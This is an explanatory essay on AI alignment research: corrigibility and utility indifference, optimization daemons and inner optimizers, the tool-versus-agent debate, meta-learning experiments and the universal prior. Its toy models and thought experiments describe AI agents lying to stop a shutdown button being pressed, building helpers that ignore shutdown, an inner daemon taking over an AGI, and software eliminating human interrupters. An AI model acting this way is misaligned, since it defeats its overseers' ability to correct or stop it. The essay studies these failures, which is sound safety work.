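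The day AI can easily check that the night AI follows the same rule, but this shows only that the night AI will be as careful as the day AI. The rule requires a proof that the plant will be safe. The day AI could instead give the night AI a weaker logic, one that T can prove trustworthy. But the night AI would then have to give its own successor a weaker logic still, and after enough generations there would be little logic left.

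Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but thought they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would build successors like themselves. *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility, which is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

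Even a complete solution would not correct a mistake in the day AI's idea of what counts as safe. A successor that faithfully copies its goals would copy the mistake, so humans would need some way to step in.

### Passing on the off switch

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its makers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. They don't expect this by default because of instrumental convergence: staying switched on and keeping its goals unchanged would help an AI achieve most goals. Under their definition, a corrigible AI may create new agents only if those are corrigible too, since otherwise its makers could switch it off and still have to deal with the agents it had built.

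Their toy model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent sees which and acts again. The programmers have one scoring rule for normal work, U_N, and another for a proper shutdown, U_S. They want to combine the two into a single rule U under which the agent:

- shuts down if someone presses the button
- doesn't try to prevent the press
- doesn't try to cause it
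- builds only helpers that obey shutdown commands too
- otherwise does its normal work.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 2, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent expects 6 points. If it can give up 1 point to tell a lie that stops the programmers from ever pressing, it gets 9, so it lies. If shutting down is worth 20, it expects 15 and could get 20 by making sure that they press, perhaps by doing something alarming. If shutting down is worth exactly 10, it gains nothing by causing or preventing a press. But this balance won't last, because an agent that won the lottery, for example, would have more to lose from a shutdown.

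Soares and colleagues therefore use a variation on a method of Armstrong's, called utility indifference, which adds a correction that moves with the agent's prospects. Write a₁ for the agent's first action and E for an expected value. Then:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

f(a₁) = E[U_N, given no press, after a₁] − E[U_S, given a press, after a₁]

The correction replaces the score the agent expects from shutting down with the score it would have expected from carrying on, so the agent values a press of the shutdown button and no press equally. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button and won't give up any normal value just to change the chance of a press.

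They also prove that it fails the condition about helpers. In their example, an agent starting a construction project has to write the software that will control the heavy machinery. It can include a command that halts the machines safely when someone presses the button, but adding it takes a little time. Suppose the delay loses the agent 1 point out of 100, and machines that keep running after a shutdown count as minus 1,000 on the shutdown score.

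| | No stop command | Stop command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal score if nobody presses | 100 | 99 |
| Shutdown score if somebody presses | −1,000 | 0 |
| Correction | +1,100 | +99 |
| Total if somebody presses | 100 | 99 |

The agent prefers to leave the command out of its helper, even if the disaster were a million times worse, because the correction always makes up for the loss. It isn't hostile to anyone, but it won't give up anything to have a helper that obeys.

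With the same numbers and an even chance of a press, an agent without the correction would include the command, since it expects 49.5 points with the command and minus 450 without it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* makes a similar point about an agent's own code. An agent that wants to suspend itself when someone presses the button will write the code for doing so if that code is missing. But the uncorrected agent would also much prefer that nobody press the button, since it gets 99 points if they don't and 0 if they do. The correction that stops it from trying to influence whether the button is pressed also stops it from caring whether its machines obey.

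Soares and colleagues think this will be hard to repair. If the agent must behave exactly like one that cares only about normal work until someone presses the button, it can't use any resources to prepare for shutdown. If it may use some, somebody has to decide how much. An agent told to preserve shutdown "at all costs" might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They also reject penalizing the agent for building subagents without shutdown buttons. A penalty gives the agent a reason to search for loopholes, and they think it unwise to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is likely to fail.

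The corrected agent also has a reason to arrange for its own shutdown button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected score given no press would be 10. The correction gives the agent that same 10 when the arm presses the button, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about what an action causes might fix this, but they are less hopeful about the machinery.

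### Helpers that nobody meant to build

The machinery software is a helper that somebody built on purpose with too few safeguards. The agent knows that the software has no stop command. The result can be dreadful even if the software has no goals. To prevent this, the designers have to change what the agent cares about.

Suppose instead that the agent searches through millions of candidate programs and keeps the one that finishes test buildings fastest. That program might be a planner with its own aims, and might ignore a shutdown command whenever stopping would interfere with those aims. Even an agent that cared a great deal about shutdown could install it by mistake. This mistake can't happen in the toy model, because the description of each action includes whether the helper can be shut down, and the agent always knows which action it is taking. The day AI in the chemical plant likewise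 starts from a proof about what the night AI will do, which it can write only because it knows the night AI's rule. Dai's 2003 suggestion to give internal agents no way to spread memes also helps only someone who knows the agents are there.

The same decision can produce both kinds of helper. People who run a chess tournament for AIs intend to get a strong chess player, but its goals are accidental.

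Soares and colleagues mention a real search that had an unplanned result. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a simple kind of simulated evolution, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the solutions used the tracks on the computer's circuit board as a radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. The radio had no goals, so it is weak evidence about how often a search would produce a planner. But it met the search's criterion, and Bird and Layzell had to work out afterwards what the search had produced.

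## What did the 2016 page on optimization daemons claim?

Yudkowsky's Arbital page on optimization daemons, which seems to have introduced the term, is a few hundred words long. He probably wrote it in 2016, though nobody seems to have recorded the exact day. Taylor's posts of February 2017 are consistent with 2016.

### What counts as a daemon

Yudkowsky first claims that a system under a large amount of optimization pressure can turn into an optimizer, or even an intelligence. Optimization pressure is roughly how intensive a search is, which depends on how many variants it tries and how strictly it picks among them. When heavy pressure "crystallizes" a system into an optimizer, Yudkowsky calls the result a daemon of whatever applied the pressure, so by this definition humans are daemons of natural selection.

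This definition is broad. Yudkowsky wanted the word especially for optimizers that are powerful, more powerful than the process that produced them, or misaligned with it, but he didn't limit it to those. A weak inner optimizer whose goals exactly matched its makers' would still count, so finding a daemon wouldn't by itself mean that anything had gone wrong.

The page also adds a step to the story about humans in Yudkowsky's 2007 essays. Natural selection first built brains whose goals fit well enough with having descendants. Once those brains began to make and share ideas, their abilities grew rapidly, and their circumstances changed so much that the old goals no longer reliably led to descendants. Dai had also given shared ideas a large role in 2003, but for changing what people believed they should do, while the page says they changed what people could do. On the page's account, a system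 can become dangerous without its goals changing, by getting much better at pursuing them.

In Yudkowsky's other example, an AGI (an AI with general abilities like a person's) heavily optimizes one of its own internal systems, and a daemon suddenly takes over the AGI. The daemon's goal is to maximize something that used to rise and fall with the amount of available RAM, the computer's working memory.

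Yudkowsky gave this example one sentence and left out the details. One way to fill them in is to suppose that the AGI repeatedly tests new versions of its memory-management program and keeps whichever leaves the most memory free. The winner is a planner whose goal is a high number on a gauge of free memory. As long as the planner can raise the number only by freeing memory, it does its job. Later it finds a way to write to the gauge directly and works out that the rest of the AGI might stop it, which gives it a reason to act against the AGI.

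In this example the AGI runs the search itself, so a part that it made could take control of it even if its designers had given it exactly the right goals.

Yudkowsky expected some readers to hope that daemons tend to be nicer than whatever made them, since natural selection has no kindness yet produced humans, who have some. He referred these readers to the orthogonality thesis and told them to stare at it until it became intuitive. The hope is also weak because humans are the ones judging themselves nicer than natural selection, and any creature that a search produced would probably prefer its own values to those of the search.

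However, Yudkowsky claimed only that the human case gives no reason to expect a humane daemon, and there could be other reasons to expect one. For example, Pope's argument that AI systems pick up human values from their training data doesn't rely on selection tending to produce kind creatures.

### Four conditions

Yudkowsky wanted at least one of four things to be true anywhere that any optimization was going on:

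- The pressure is "knowably and reliably" too weak to create daemons.
- The search covers such a restricted range of designs that none of them could be a daemon.
- The AI understands optimization and daemons well enough to avoid creating one.
- The AI creates only thinking subagents that share all its goals and safety properties.

The word "anywhere" makes this much harder than it looks, because an AGI might search for many things, such as better memory managers, weather predictions or pump designs, and each search would need its own protection. Suppose it runs 200 searches, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of meeting one of the conditions. The chance that all 200 do is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

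### Keeping the search weak or narrow

Knowing that a search's pressure is too weak to make a daemon requires knowing how much pressure the search applies and how much a daemon takes. Yudkowsky's measure in bits helps with the first. For instance, keeping the best of 1,024 designs gives 10 bits of selection. Nobody knows the second amount, and it may not be the right thing to ask for, because so much depends on how the search works.

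If a working planner needs 100 switches in exactly the right positions, blind guessing would take about 2¹⁰⁰ tries, or a million trillion trillion. A search whose score rises a little with each correct switch can flip them one by one, keep the flips that help, and finish within 100 tries. A limit on computing power that kept blind guessing from finding the planner would not stop this search. People may also overlook some sources of selection pressure. For example, a team that trains a network, dislikes the result and starts again is selecting among networks.

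Yudkowsky thought the pressure seemed too weak in all systems at the time, "modulo the 'knowably' part". But the condition requires that someone know it is too weak, so strictly speaking none of those systems met it. His remark describes the systems of about 2016 and is no guide to the much larger ones that came later. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) still advertised to possible recruits the related question of whether there is a loophole-free way to put an upper limit on the optimization inside an optimizer.

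The condition about restricted designs avoids the need to measure pressure. Some searches adjust something Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Others search a much more limited range of designs. Yudkowsky's example is a neural network with three layers, fewer than a trillion neurons and no recurrence, which means that signals never loop back. Yudkowsky wrote that such networks will probably not produce daemons however hard anyone optimizes them.

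This is plausible, because planning usually takes many steps in a row and the network has room for very few. But the condition requires that the designs "cannot possibly" include a daemon, and Yudkowsky says only "probably" about the example. A shallow network could also act like a planner without planning. There are about 550 billion possible patterns of 39 yes-or-no inputs, so a network of under a trillion neurons could use one neuron for each pattern and store the answer that some planner would have given. It would act exactly as the planner would on those patterns, but it couldn't handle anything else.

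A more practical worry is that people rarely use a network on its own. A program can repeatedly feed a network's output back to it as input and give it somewhere to keep notes. The whole arrangement then has loops even though the network has none, so a proof about the network might not cover the whole arrangement. Also, an AI that can do almost any mental task presumably needs a wide range of possible designs somewhere, and the condition fails there.

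Yudkowsky seems to have made the same point in another passage, which asksathvik quotes in *AI systems as Optimization daemons* after following a link from one of Christiano's posts. The passage is probably the summary of the daemons page, because its last two sentences match the page word for word and Arbital's index *By Likes* shows that the site's pages had separate summaries.

According to the page, if you put enough computing power into optimizing "a Turing-general policy", a rule for acting that could be any program, and score it only by its results, you get a new optimizer that "probably isn't perfectly aligned" with the score. This is a stronger claim than the one that opens the page, which is only that heavy optimization pressure can produce an optimizer. It also connects the first two conditions, since the trouble requires both a lot of computing power and an unrestricted range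 of designs.

The passage also mentions scoring by results, which asksathvik compares to judging a chef only on the taste of the food. A health inspector would also check the kitchen. Yudkowsky's list of remedies leaves out the equivalent step, which is to check how candidates work as well as how they score.

### Relying on the AI to prevent daemons

The other two conditions assume an AI that already wants to help. In one, the AI understands the problem well enough to avoid setting up mechanisms "outside the AI" that do their own reasoning. "Outside" presumably means outside the AI's main line of thought, since the daemon in the RAM example grew in one of the AGI's internal systems.

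For this to work, the AI has to be able to tell which programs reason, and its designers have to know that it can, which is hard to check when people have no precise definition of an optimizer. Yudkowsky also pointed out that if the AI's rule excludes one particular type of daemon, it may run into the "nearest unblocked neighbor". Arbital has a separate page on this problem, called "nearest unblocked strategy". When someone patches an agent's preferences to rule out a bad solution, the agent is likely to choose the most similar solution that the patch doesn't cover, because whatever made the first one attractive is still there.

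A search can do the same unintentionally. Suppose an AI is choosing among a million candidate programs, a thousand of which are planners, and its test for planners catches 99 per cent of them, so ten get through. If planners are the best at the task, the search will still pick a planner, but one that the test can't recognize. If they aren't, the test was hardly necessary, because the search would have picked another kind of program anyway.

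An AI can monitor the searches it runs, but not the training that made it. If a daemon arises during that training, the AI that was supposed to prevent daemons may be one itself. So even if this condition covers everything the AI does later, something else has to protect the original training.

The remaining condition lets the AI create subagents as long as they share all of its goals and safety properties. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that has little impact on the world, doesn't optimize too hard, stops when someone presses a button and sticks to the task it was given. Its subagents should have the same properties and obey the same button. But researchers didn't know how to build even the first AI. In their machine learning research agenda for MIRI, Taylor and colleagues (2016) listed as open problems how to get a system to pursue its goals with few side effects and how to get it to stop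 once it has achieved them fairly well.

Copying the AI's properties into its subagents isn't always enough, either. Suppose an AI must not disturb more than a tonne of matter, and it builds a thousand helpers with the same limit. Together they may disturb a thousand tonnes, even if each one keeps to its limit. Yudkowsky saw this problem with optimizing too hard, and asked that the subagents not do so "in conjunction with the original AI". The helpers would need a shared limit and a way to track what the others had used.

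An AI with a safety property may not care whether its helpers have it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had shown this with an agent that obeyed its shutdown button but left the stop command out of the machinery it built. The condition also protects against a subagent only if the AI knows it is creating one. In the RAM example, the AGI may have thought it was just tuning a component.

### What Yudkowsky argued and what he assumed

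The example of humans supports the claim that heavy optimization can produce an optimizer with its own goals. Most of the rest is assertion. Yudkowsky didn't name a learning algorithm that would do this in an AI, or explain how one would arrive at a planner rather than a large collection of habits that might score just as well. He also gave no probability that this would happen, and one can't be estimated from the human case.

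The idea of a takeover has even less support. Humans escaped natural selection partly because selection has no awareness. An AGI could inspect its own parts and delete one that was behaving oddly, so a daemon would have to avoid detection or be cleverer than the AGI. Below one copy of the Arbital page, a reader called Eli wondered how often a daemon would be more intelligent than the system that produced it and had conflicting intuitions, but Yudkowsky didn't address this.

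Some of these gaps matter less than they seem to, because the page sets out what a safe AI would need. An engineer can ask for proof that a bridge will hold without first proving that it will fall. But anyone choosing between work on daemons and work on other dangers needs some idea of the odds, and the page doesn't give one.

### How MIRI used the idea

Daemons were not among the eight topics in the agenda that Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016, but a year later MIRI had a category for the problem. In its December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) wrote that an optimization process "is likely to construct subprocesses that pursue many different goals", and that dealing with this meant limiting the ways such subprocesses arise. The word "likely" makes this a stronger claim than the opening of Yudkowsky's page, but the appeal offers no more support for it than the page does. MIRI called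 the category "subsystem alignment" on its own site and "subagent avoidance", apparently the older name, in the version it posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The newer name also fits Yudkowsky's last condition, that an AI may have subagents as long as they are safe.

MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) recommended Yudkowsky's page as introductory reading on subsystem alignment. It described the problem as keeping a system's parts from working at cross purposes, and above all keeping the system from creating internal processes that optimize for unintended goals. The only central problem it named was benign induction, or learning from data in a way that hostile agents can't exploit. That problem concerns ideal predictors, which are very different from memory managers and neural networks. Scott Garrabrant, the MIRI researcher who made the forecasts, expected "weak-to-modest"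 progress in 2018, a 2 on a scale of 1 to 5.

In *2017 in review* (November 2018), MIRI counted "orienting toward the subsystem alignment problem at all" among the more significant changes in its 2017 research. It credited discussions that included Yudkowsky's page, Christiano's post on the universal prior and Taylor's post on benign induction.

The *2018 update*, published the same month under Soares's name, applies the worry to a particular way of building AI, though it doesn't use the word "daemon". Soares feared that people would reach AGI through huge amounts of gradient descent and then find that the system's internal targets were very different from the ones they had trained it on. Soares wrote that there were "various reasons" not to expect a large system trained to optimize for something to internally optimize for it, but didn't list them, and admitted to being confused about parts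 of the question. One of MIRI's new projects was to look for a replacement for gradient descent that would be easier to understand and to aim. MIRI had also decided to keep most of its new results private, so outsiders had little way to judge how the search was going.

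## Why would a powerful search settle on something that pursues goals?

Yudkowsky's Arbital page didn't explain why a search would settle on a planner. Other writers had been supplying pieces of a reason since about 2012, mostly while arguing about something else. Put together, the pieces make this argument:

1. Hard and varied tasks reward planning, because a system that can work out what to do in a new situation beats one with only stock responses.
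2. A planner can be much shorter than a list of the answers it would give, so a search that favours compact solutions will tend to reach the planner first.
3. A search that scores candidates only by their results can't see what a planner is aiming at.
4. Many different aims give the same results for as long as the search lasts.

If all this holds, a powerful search on hard tasks may produce a planner with a goal nobody chose. The claims about planning and length are easier to dispute than the claims about scores, which are close to true by definition.

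### Why a planner can be shorter than its answers

Suppose each question is a map of a maze, four squares by five, with one bit per square to mark it as wall or floor. The system has to say whether you can get from the top left corner to the bottom right. There are 2²⁰ possible maps, so a table with a one-bit answer for each takes 1,048,576 bits.

A program can do the same job by marking the starting square, repeatedly marking every floor square next to a marked one until nothing changes, and then checking whether the exit is marked. That might take 2,000 bits, or about 250 typed characters, which is roughly 500 times shorter than the table. If the maze grows to five squares by six, the table needs 1,073,741,824 bits, while the program only needs new values for the height and width.

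There are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways to fill in the answers but fewer than 2²⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than 2,000 bits, so almost no table can be generated by a program that short. The maze table can be, because a single rule produces all of its answers.

A preference for short solutions favors general rules, but a general rule needn't involve planning. A program that tests whether a 20-bit number is prime is far shorter than a table of the answers, and it does no planning. The general rule involves planning only when the right answer depends on looking ahead through the results of possible actions, as in chess or running a business. Recognizing a cat in a photograph probably doesn't require that.

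### Narrow tasks and slow planners

If only 50 of the maze maps ever come up, a list of those maps with their answers takes 50 × 21 = 1,050 bits, about half the length of the program. The list stays shorter than the program until there are about 95 maps. So a search on a narrow task may reasonably settle on a list.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* later treated breadth more systematically. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of that work, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the task and the training method together decide whether an inner optimizer appears. One reason they give is that an outer search that tunes a separate rule for each of 100 kinds of task has to divide its effort a hundred ways, whereas if it finds a planner, the planner can work out the rest for each task as it comes up. The blog post *Motivating mesa-optimization* predicts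 inner optimizers mainly in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward to make a series of choices, and not in, say, a program that sorts inputs into two classes.

Planning also takes time. Looking up an answer takes one step, but a planner that considers 30 moves at each turn and looks six turns ahead has 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences to compare. If the system must answer within a fixed number of steps, stored rules of thumb may be the only thing that works, even if they take up far more room. Limiting time therefore pushes a search away from planners, whereas limiting length pushes it towards them. Christiano's 2018 question about the smallest circuit that solves a problem involves a mix of these limits. Strong systems can combine planning with stored knowledge. Deep Blue searched billions of move sequences, then rated the final positions with a stored evaluation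 method.

The maze example also differs from real training in assuming that the search prefers short programs. Gradient descent doesn't directly select for short programs, and a large network has room for many stored answers. Gradient descent may still favour compact rules for other reasons, but how strongly it does so depends on training and can't be calculated from the size of a table.

### What the score leaves open

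If the search does find a planner, the planner will contain a model of the world, a method of comparing plans, and a criterion for what counts as a good plan. The model and the method are probably large, but the criterion can be tiny, and it can be swapped without changing the rest. For example, "reach the exit" and "reach the corner furthest from the start" lead to the same plan in every maze above.

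If a criterion takes 20 bits to write down, there are about a million possible criteria. If one in a thousand of them leads to the right answer on every training task, about a thousand get a perfect score, and the search can't use the score to choose among them.

The intended criterion would have a one in a thousand chance only if the search were equally likely to land on each of the thousand. It might be the simplest, or the easiest to reach from where training began, but so might an unwanted one. The argument shows that a wrong goal is possible, but how likely it is depends on the search.

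### The argument over tool AI

Several of these points first came up in a dispute about whether a powerful AI needs goals at all. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell didn't plan to recommend the organization that later became MIRI. One complaint was that its staff assumed a powerful AI would be an agent. He pointed to Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, but doesn't drive the car and has no reason to trick anyone.

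Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions that both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. A tool then displays the result for people to use, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always comes in separable steps of this kind.

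Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He noted that most software doesn't make suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without asking permission. His most relevant objection here was to Karnofsky's sketch of the calculation as a loop that goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and keeps the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that Google Maps can't do this even for roads. It has to use a method that tries promising routes first, and the faster methods don't guarantee the best route.

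Harder problems make this worse. Anyone can check exactly what a series of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but by Yudkowsky's account it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that did better than people on such problems would need to do original computer science and write its own code. Its answers would depend partly on what it was maximizing and partly on which answers its methods could easily produce.

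Yudkowsky didn't mention inner optimizers there, but one could arise this way. If a tool searches for programs to solve its problems and finds a planner, then its calculating step contains what Karnofsky wanted to keep out by dropping the doing step.

Displaying the answer isn't automatically safe either. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which someone asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. In Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents*, a tool asked to prevent human suffering offers two plans, one to kill everybody and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. That choice is easy, but people could accept a plan with a subtler drawback. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong added that the tool is itself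 an especially useful resource for its owner, so for almost any goal, the best plan may be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". A tool could recommend this without any hidden aim, because the plan ranks highest.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that the search itself could be dangerous. He imagined a programmer who writes a formal test of success and leaves the software to find something that passes. Sufficiently sophisticated software would also manage its own search, planning where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. The plan most likely to find a solution in the allotted time might start with getting more computers and "the elimination of potential interrupters (such as human beings)". At that point, Bostrom wrote, the software would seem less like a tool and more like an agent. If powerful search can produce this behaviour unplanned,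 he thought it better to build an agent deliberately, so that the programmers could more easily see which criteria it would end up following.

The software in Bostrom's story pursues the goal it was built to pursue, finding a solution in time, but it goes surprisingly far to do so. To act this way, it must have a model of the wider world and some way to act on it. A route finder chooses only among roads, so it will never buy a second computer, however long it runs. Bostrom gave a reason to expect that people would build software with these broader abilities. The jobs in a modern economy are too many and change too fast for special-purpose programs, so software that can learn, reason and plan across all of them would have great advantages.

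*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes a broader case that is partly economic. If a human's approval takes up half the time of every trade, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the human partner had become a liability by around 2007, when opponents' programs were winning by exploiting errors as small as a misclick.

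Gwern also argued that agents learn better because they can choose what data to collect and how long to think. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It went from professional level to superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that the records didn't contain. An agent can also always hold back and only give answers, so Gwern reasoned that the best agent should at least equal the best tool, if it has enough data to learn when to hold back.

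Most of this argument concerns what people will choose to build, but it also bears on goals that nobody intended, because some of the choices Gwern describes happen inside a network. Many networks select which parts of the input to work on, and some decide how long to keep computing. If such choices improve the score, training will find them. But picking which word of a sentence to look at again is far from wanting something, and Gwern uses "agent" for both. Gwern even applies the term to Google Maps, arguing that a company that keeps testing changes on its users to increase traffic has made the whole service into a "secret agent", whatever its designers intended.

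The essay also repeats Bostrom's worry that planning could arise inside a tool. Gwern later added that the worry had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, proved so good at imitating agents.

### What recurrent networks learned in 2016

In November 2016, two groups reported experiments in which training had produced a second learning process inside a network. These experiments were the best laboratory evidence at the time that this could happen, though neither group was writing about daemons.

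Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. They used ordinary reinforcement learning on a long series of related tasks, and at each step they gave the network its last action and the resulting reward as input. Then they froze its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Any learning after that had to happen in the internal state, which they reset at the start of every new task.

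In one task the network faced two slot machines with unknown odds and had 100 pulls to earn as much as it could. It trained on 20,000 such pairs. On new pairs, with its weights frozen, it shifted towards the better machine and did better on average than two standard methods designed for the problem, though not as well as the Gittins index, the best method. (These are averages for the best 5 of 100 training settings.) When the experimenters withheld the rewards from its input, it did no better than chance.

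Another task shows more clearly that the network had learned a strategy. The network had five pulls across eleven machines. Nine machines paid 1, one paid 5, and the last paid between 0.1 and 1, with the amount indicating which machine paid 5. The network learned to pull the last machine once and then the best machine four times, which earns 20.55 on average. Trying the other ten machines in turn until one paid 5 would earn 11 on average.

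A third task was meant to distinguish habit from planning. It starts with a choice between two options, each of which usually leads to a different room but sometimes leads to the other's. One room gives a reward far more often than the other. Suppose you pick the option that usually leads to the left room, end up in the right room by chance, and get a reward. Someone acting from habit would repeat the choice, but a planner would switch, because the other option usually leads to the right room. The network's choices fitted the planner's pattern, even though the algorithm that trained it does no planning. Wang and colleagues warned that other interpretations of the pattern were possible.

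*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) called the outer algorithm "slow" and the learner inside the network "fast". With ten slot machines and 100 pulls, the fast learner earned 83.5 on average, against 82.8 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random pulls. In small mazes, it took about 52 steps to find a target on its first try and 39 on its second, although it sometimes forgot the target's location and explored again.

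With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it fell behind, earning 438.9 against 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins index, and it matched them. So the network could represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning hadn't found it. This is a warning about the compression step, because a short, excellent planner may exist among the candidates without the search finding it.

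These experiments show that training can produce a process that adapts to new tasks in ways that the outer algorithm doesn't. They also show that this process is suited to the tasks it was trained on, since networks trained on pairs of machines with linked odds did worse when the odds were independent. But the researchers wanted an inner learner, and they supplied the memory, the reward signal and the variety of tasks to produce one.

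The results also don't show that the network had a goal. A rule such as "stay with a machine that just paid, otherwise switch" adapts to new machines without having one. The network might have aimed at reward, aimed at finding the machine with the best odds, or followed an elaborate set of such rules, and its behavior in these tests would have looked much the same in all three cases. To find out which goal it had, if any, someone would have had to test it in a situation where two possible goals lead to different behavior, such as the blue doors for the agent that learned to seek red things.

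### Bottle caps, livers and boiling water

Many strong programs work without anything like an agent inside. Karnofsky gave Google Search, Siri and the chess program Rybka as examples. One reply is that people wrote most of that software for narrow jobs, while the worry is about what a search finds when the job is broad. But natural selection is also a search, and it produced the human visual system, which solves a very hard problem and has never shown any sign of working against the rest of the brain. Powerful search on a hard problem evidently doesn't always produce a planner. The visual system does serve a brain that plans, though, so the example is less reassuring about a network that has to do the whole job.

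To settle such cases, people would need to agree on what an optimizer is. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, took up the question in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) because Filan worried that people might write code containing an optimizer without realizing it. Filan wanted a definition that people could check by reading the code, without running it. The post argues against a popular definition, which counts a system as optimizing a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly.

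By that definition, a bottle cap optimizes for water staying in the bottle. Filan, who got this example from the MIRI researcher Abram Demski, admitted that it wasn't decisive, because Yudkowsky's test already excludes a cap, which is more simply described as a "rigid object of a certain shape" than in terms of any goal. So Filan added the example of a liver. A liver is complicated, and its owner would earn nothing without it, but it would be odd to say that the liver is optimizing its owner's bank balance.

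Some commenters tried to repair the definition. One suggested calling bottle caps and livers "downstream" of an optimizer, since a designer made the cap and evolution made the liver. Filan objected that natural selection would then be downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns. Another commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own factory, and proposed that the real difference is how many circumstances, including hostile ones, a thing can cope with. Filan later showed in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the definition also misses some real optimizers. For example, if a sprinkler would water the roses whenever a gardener didn't, her daily watering makes no difference to them, but she is still trying to keep them alive.

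One commenter thought that optimizers exist only in the observer's mind. The commenter argued that bubbles in boiling water are born, grow, split and die much as bacteria do, and that people don't call them agents because they know how bubbles work. Filan disagreed because one can understand every step of UCB, one of the slot-machine methods that Wang and colleagues' network beat, and it still seems to be optimizing. In a later review of the post, Filan said he knew of no definition that met the original request.

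What the argument from search proves depends on how "optimizer" is defined. If an optimizer is defined by its results, a big enough table of answers counts as one just as a planner does, and the compression step adds nothing to the argument. If an optimizer must search internally for the best option, as Hubinger and colleagues held in 2019, then a route finder that scores routes and picks the best one appears to qualify, and Karnofsky was right that it is harmless. Someone who found an optimizer inside a network would therefore still have to find out what it was choosing among, and by what criterion.

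## How could a simplicity prior be steered by agents inside its own hypotheses?

Christiano argued in 2016 that consequentialists in the simulated worlds that a universal prior includes could have both a motive and a way to manipulate a predictor's forecasts. Whether they would succeed depends on bit counts, so the exact form of the prior matters.

### The universal prior and its error bound

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced the universal prior in 1964. Take a general-purpose computer that reads a program p, which is a string of |p| bits, and prints more bits. The prior probability of data that begin with the string x is

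M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x. (A program that only adds bits to the end of another one in the sum doesn't count again, which keeps the total from passing one.) A 10-bit program has weight 1/1024, and an 11-bit program has 1/2048. Equivalently, M(x) is the chance that the computer's output begins with x if someone writes its program by tossing a coin, since ten tosses spell out one particular 10-bit program once in 1,024 tries.

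Suppose only three programs fit the data so far. A 10-bit program predicts that the next digit is 0, while a 12-bit program and a 13-bit program predict 1. Their weights are 8/8192, 2/8192 and 1/8192, so the probability of a 1 is 3/11, or about 27 per cent.

The real list of programs is infinite, and no computer can work through it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, counts this as one of two well-known problems with the method. The other is that a program's length depends on the computer that reads it. This effect is limited, because any general-purpose computer can run an interpreter for another computer's language, so switching computers adds at most the interpreter's length to the program's.

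The prior's main attraction is a limit on its prediction errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) recall this guarantee in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* before discussing the prior's weaknesses. If K is the length of the shortest program that prints the data correctly forever, a predictor that always bets on the digit with more weight will make at most K mistakes, however long it runs.

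Whenever the predictor guesses wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong digit and drops out. The total starts at no more than 1, so after n mistakes no more than 2^(−n) is left. The correct program never drops out, and its weight is 2^(−K). This proves that n is at most K.

If the shortest program for a camera's footage takes 1,000 bits, the predictor will make at most 1,000 mistakes in all of history. This bound limits the number of mistakes but not their timing, so all of them could come when somebody is about to act on a prediction, and one might be enough to cause harm.

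### A bad prior with nobody inside it

Leike and Hutter studied how the choice of computer used to define a universal prior affects AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI uses the prior to predict what each course of action will bring, then maximizes its expected reward. For plain prediction, a bad choice of computer adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. AIXI has no such limit, because an agent never finds out that it was wrong about an action it never tries.

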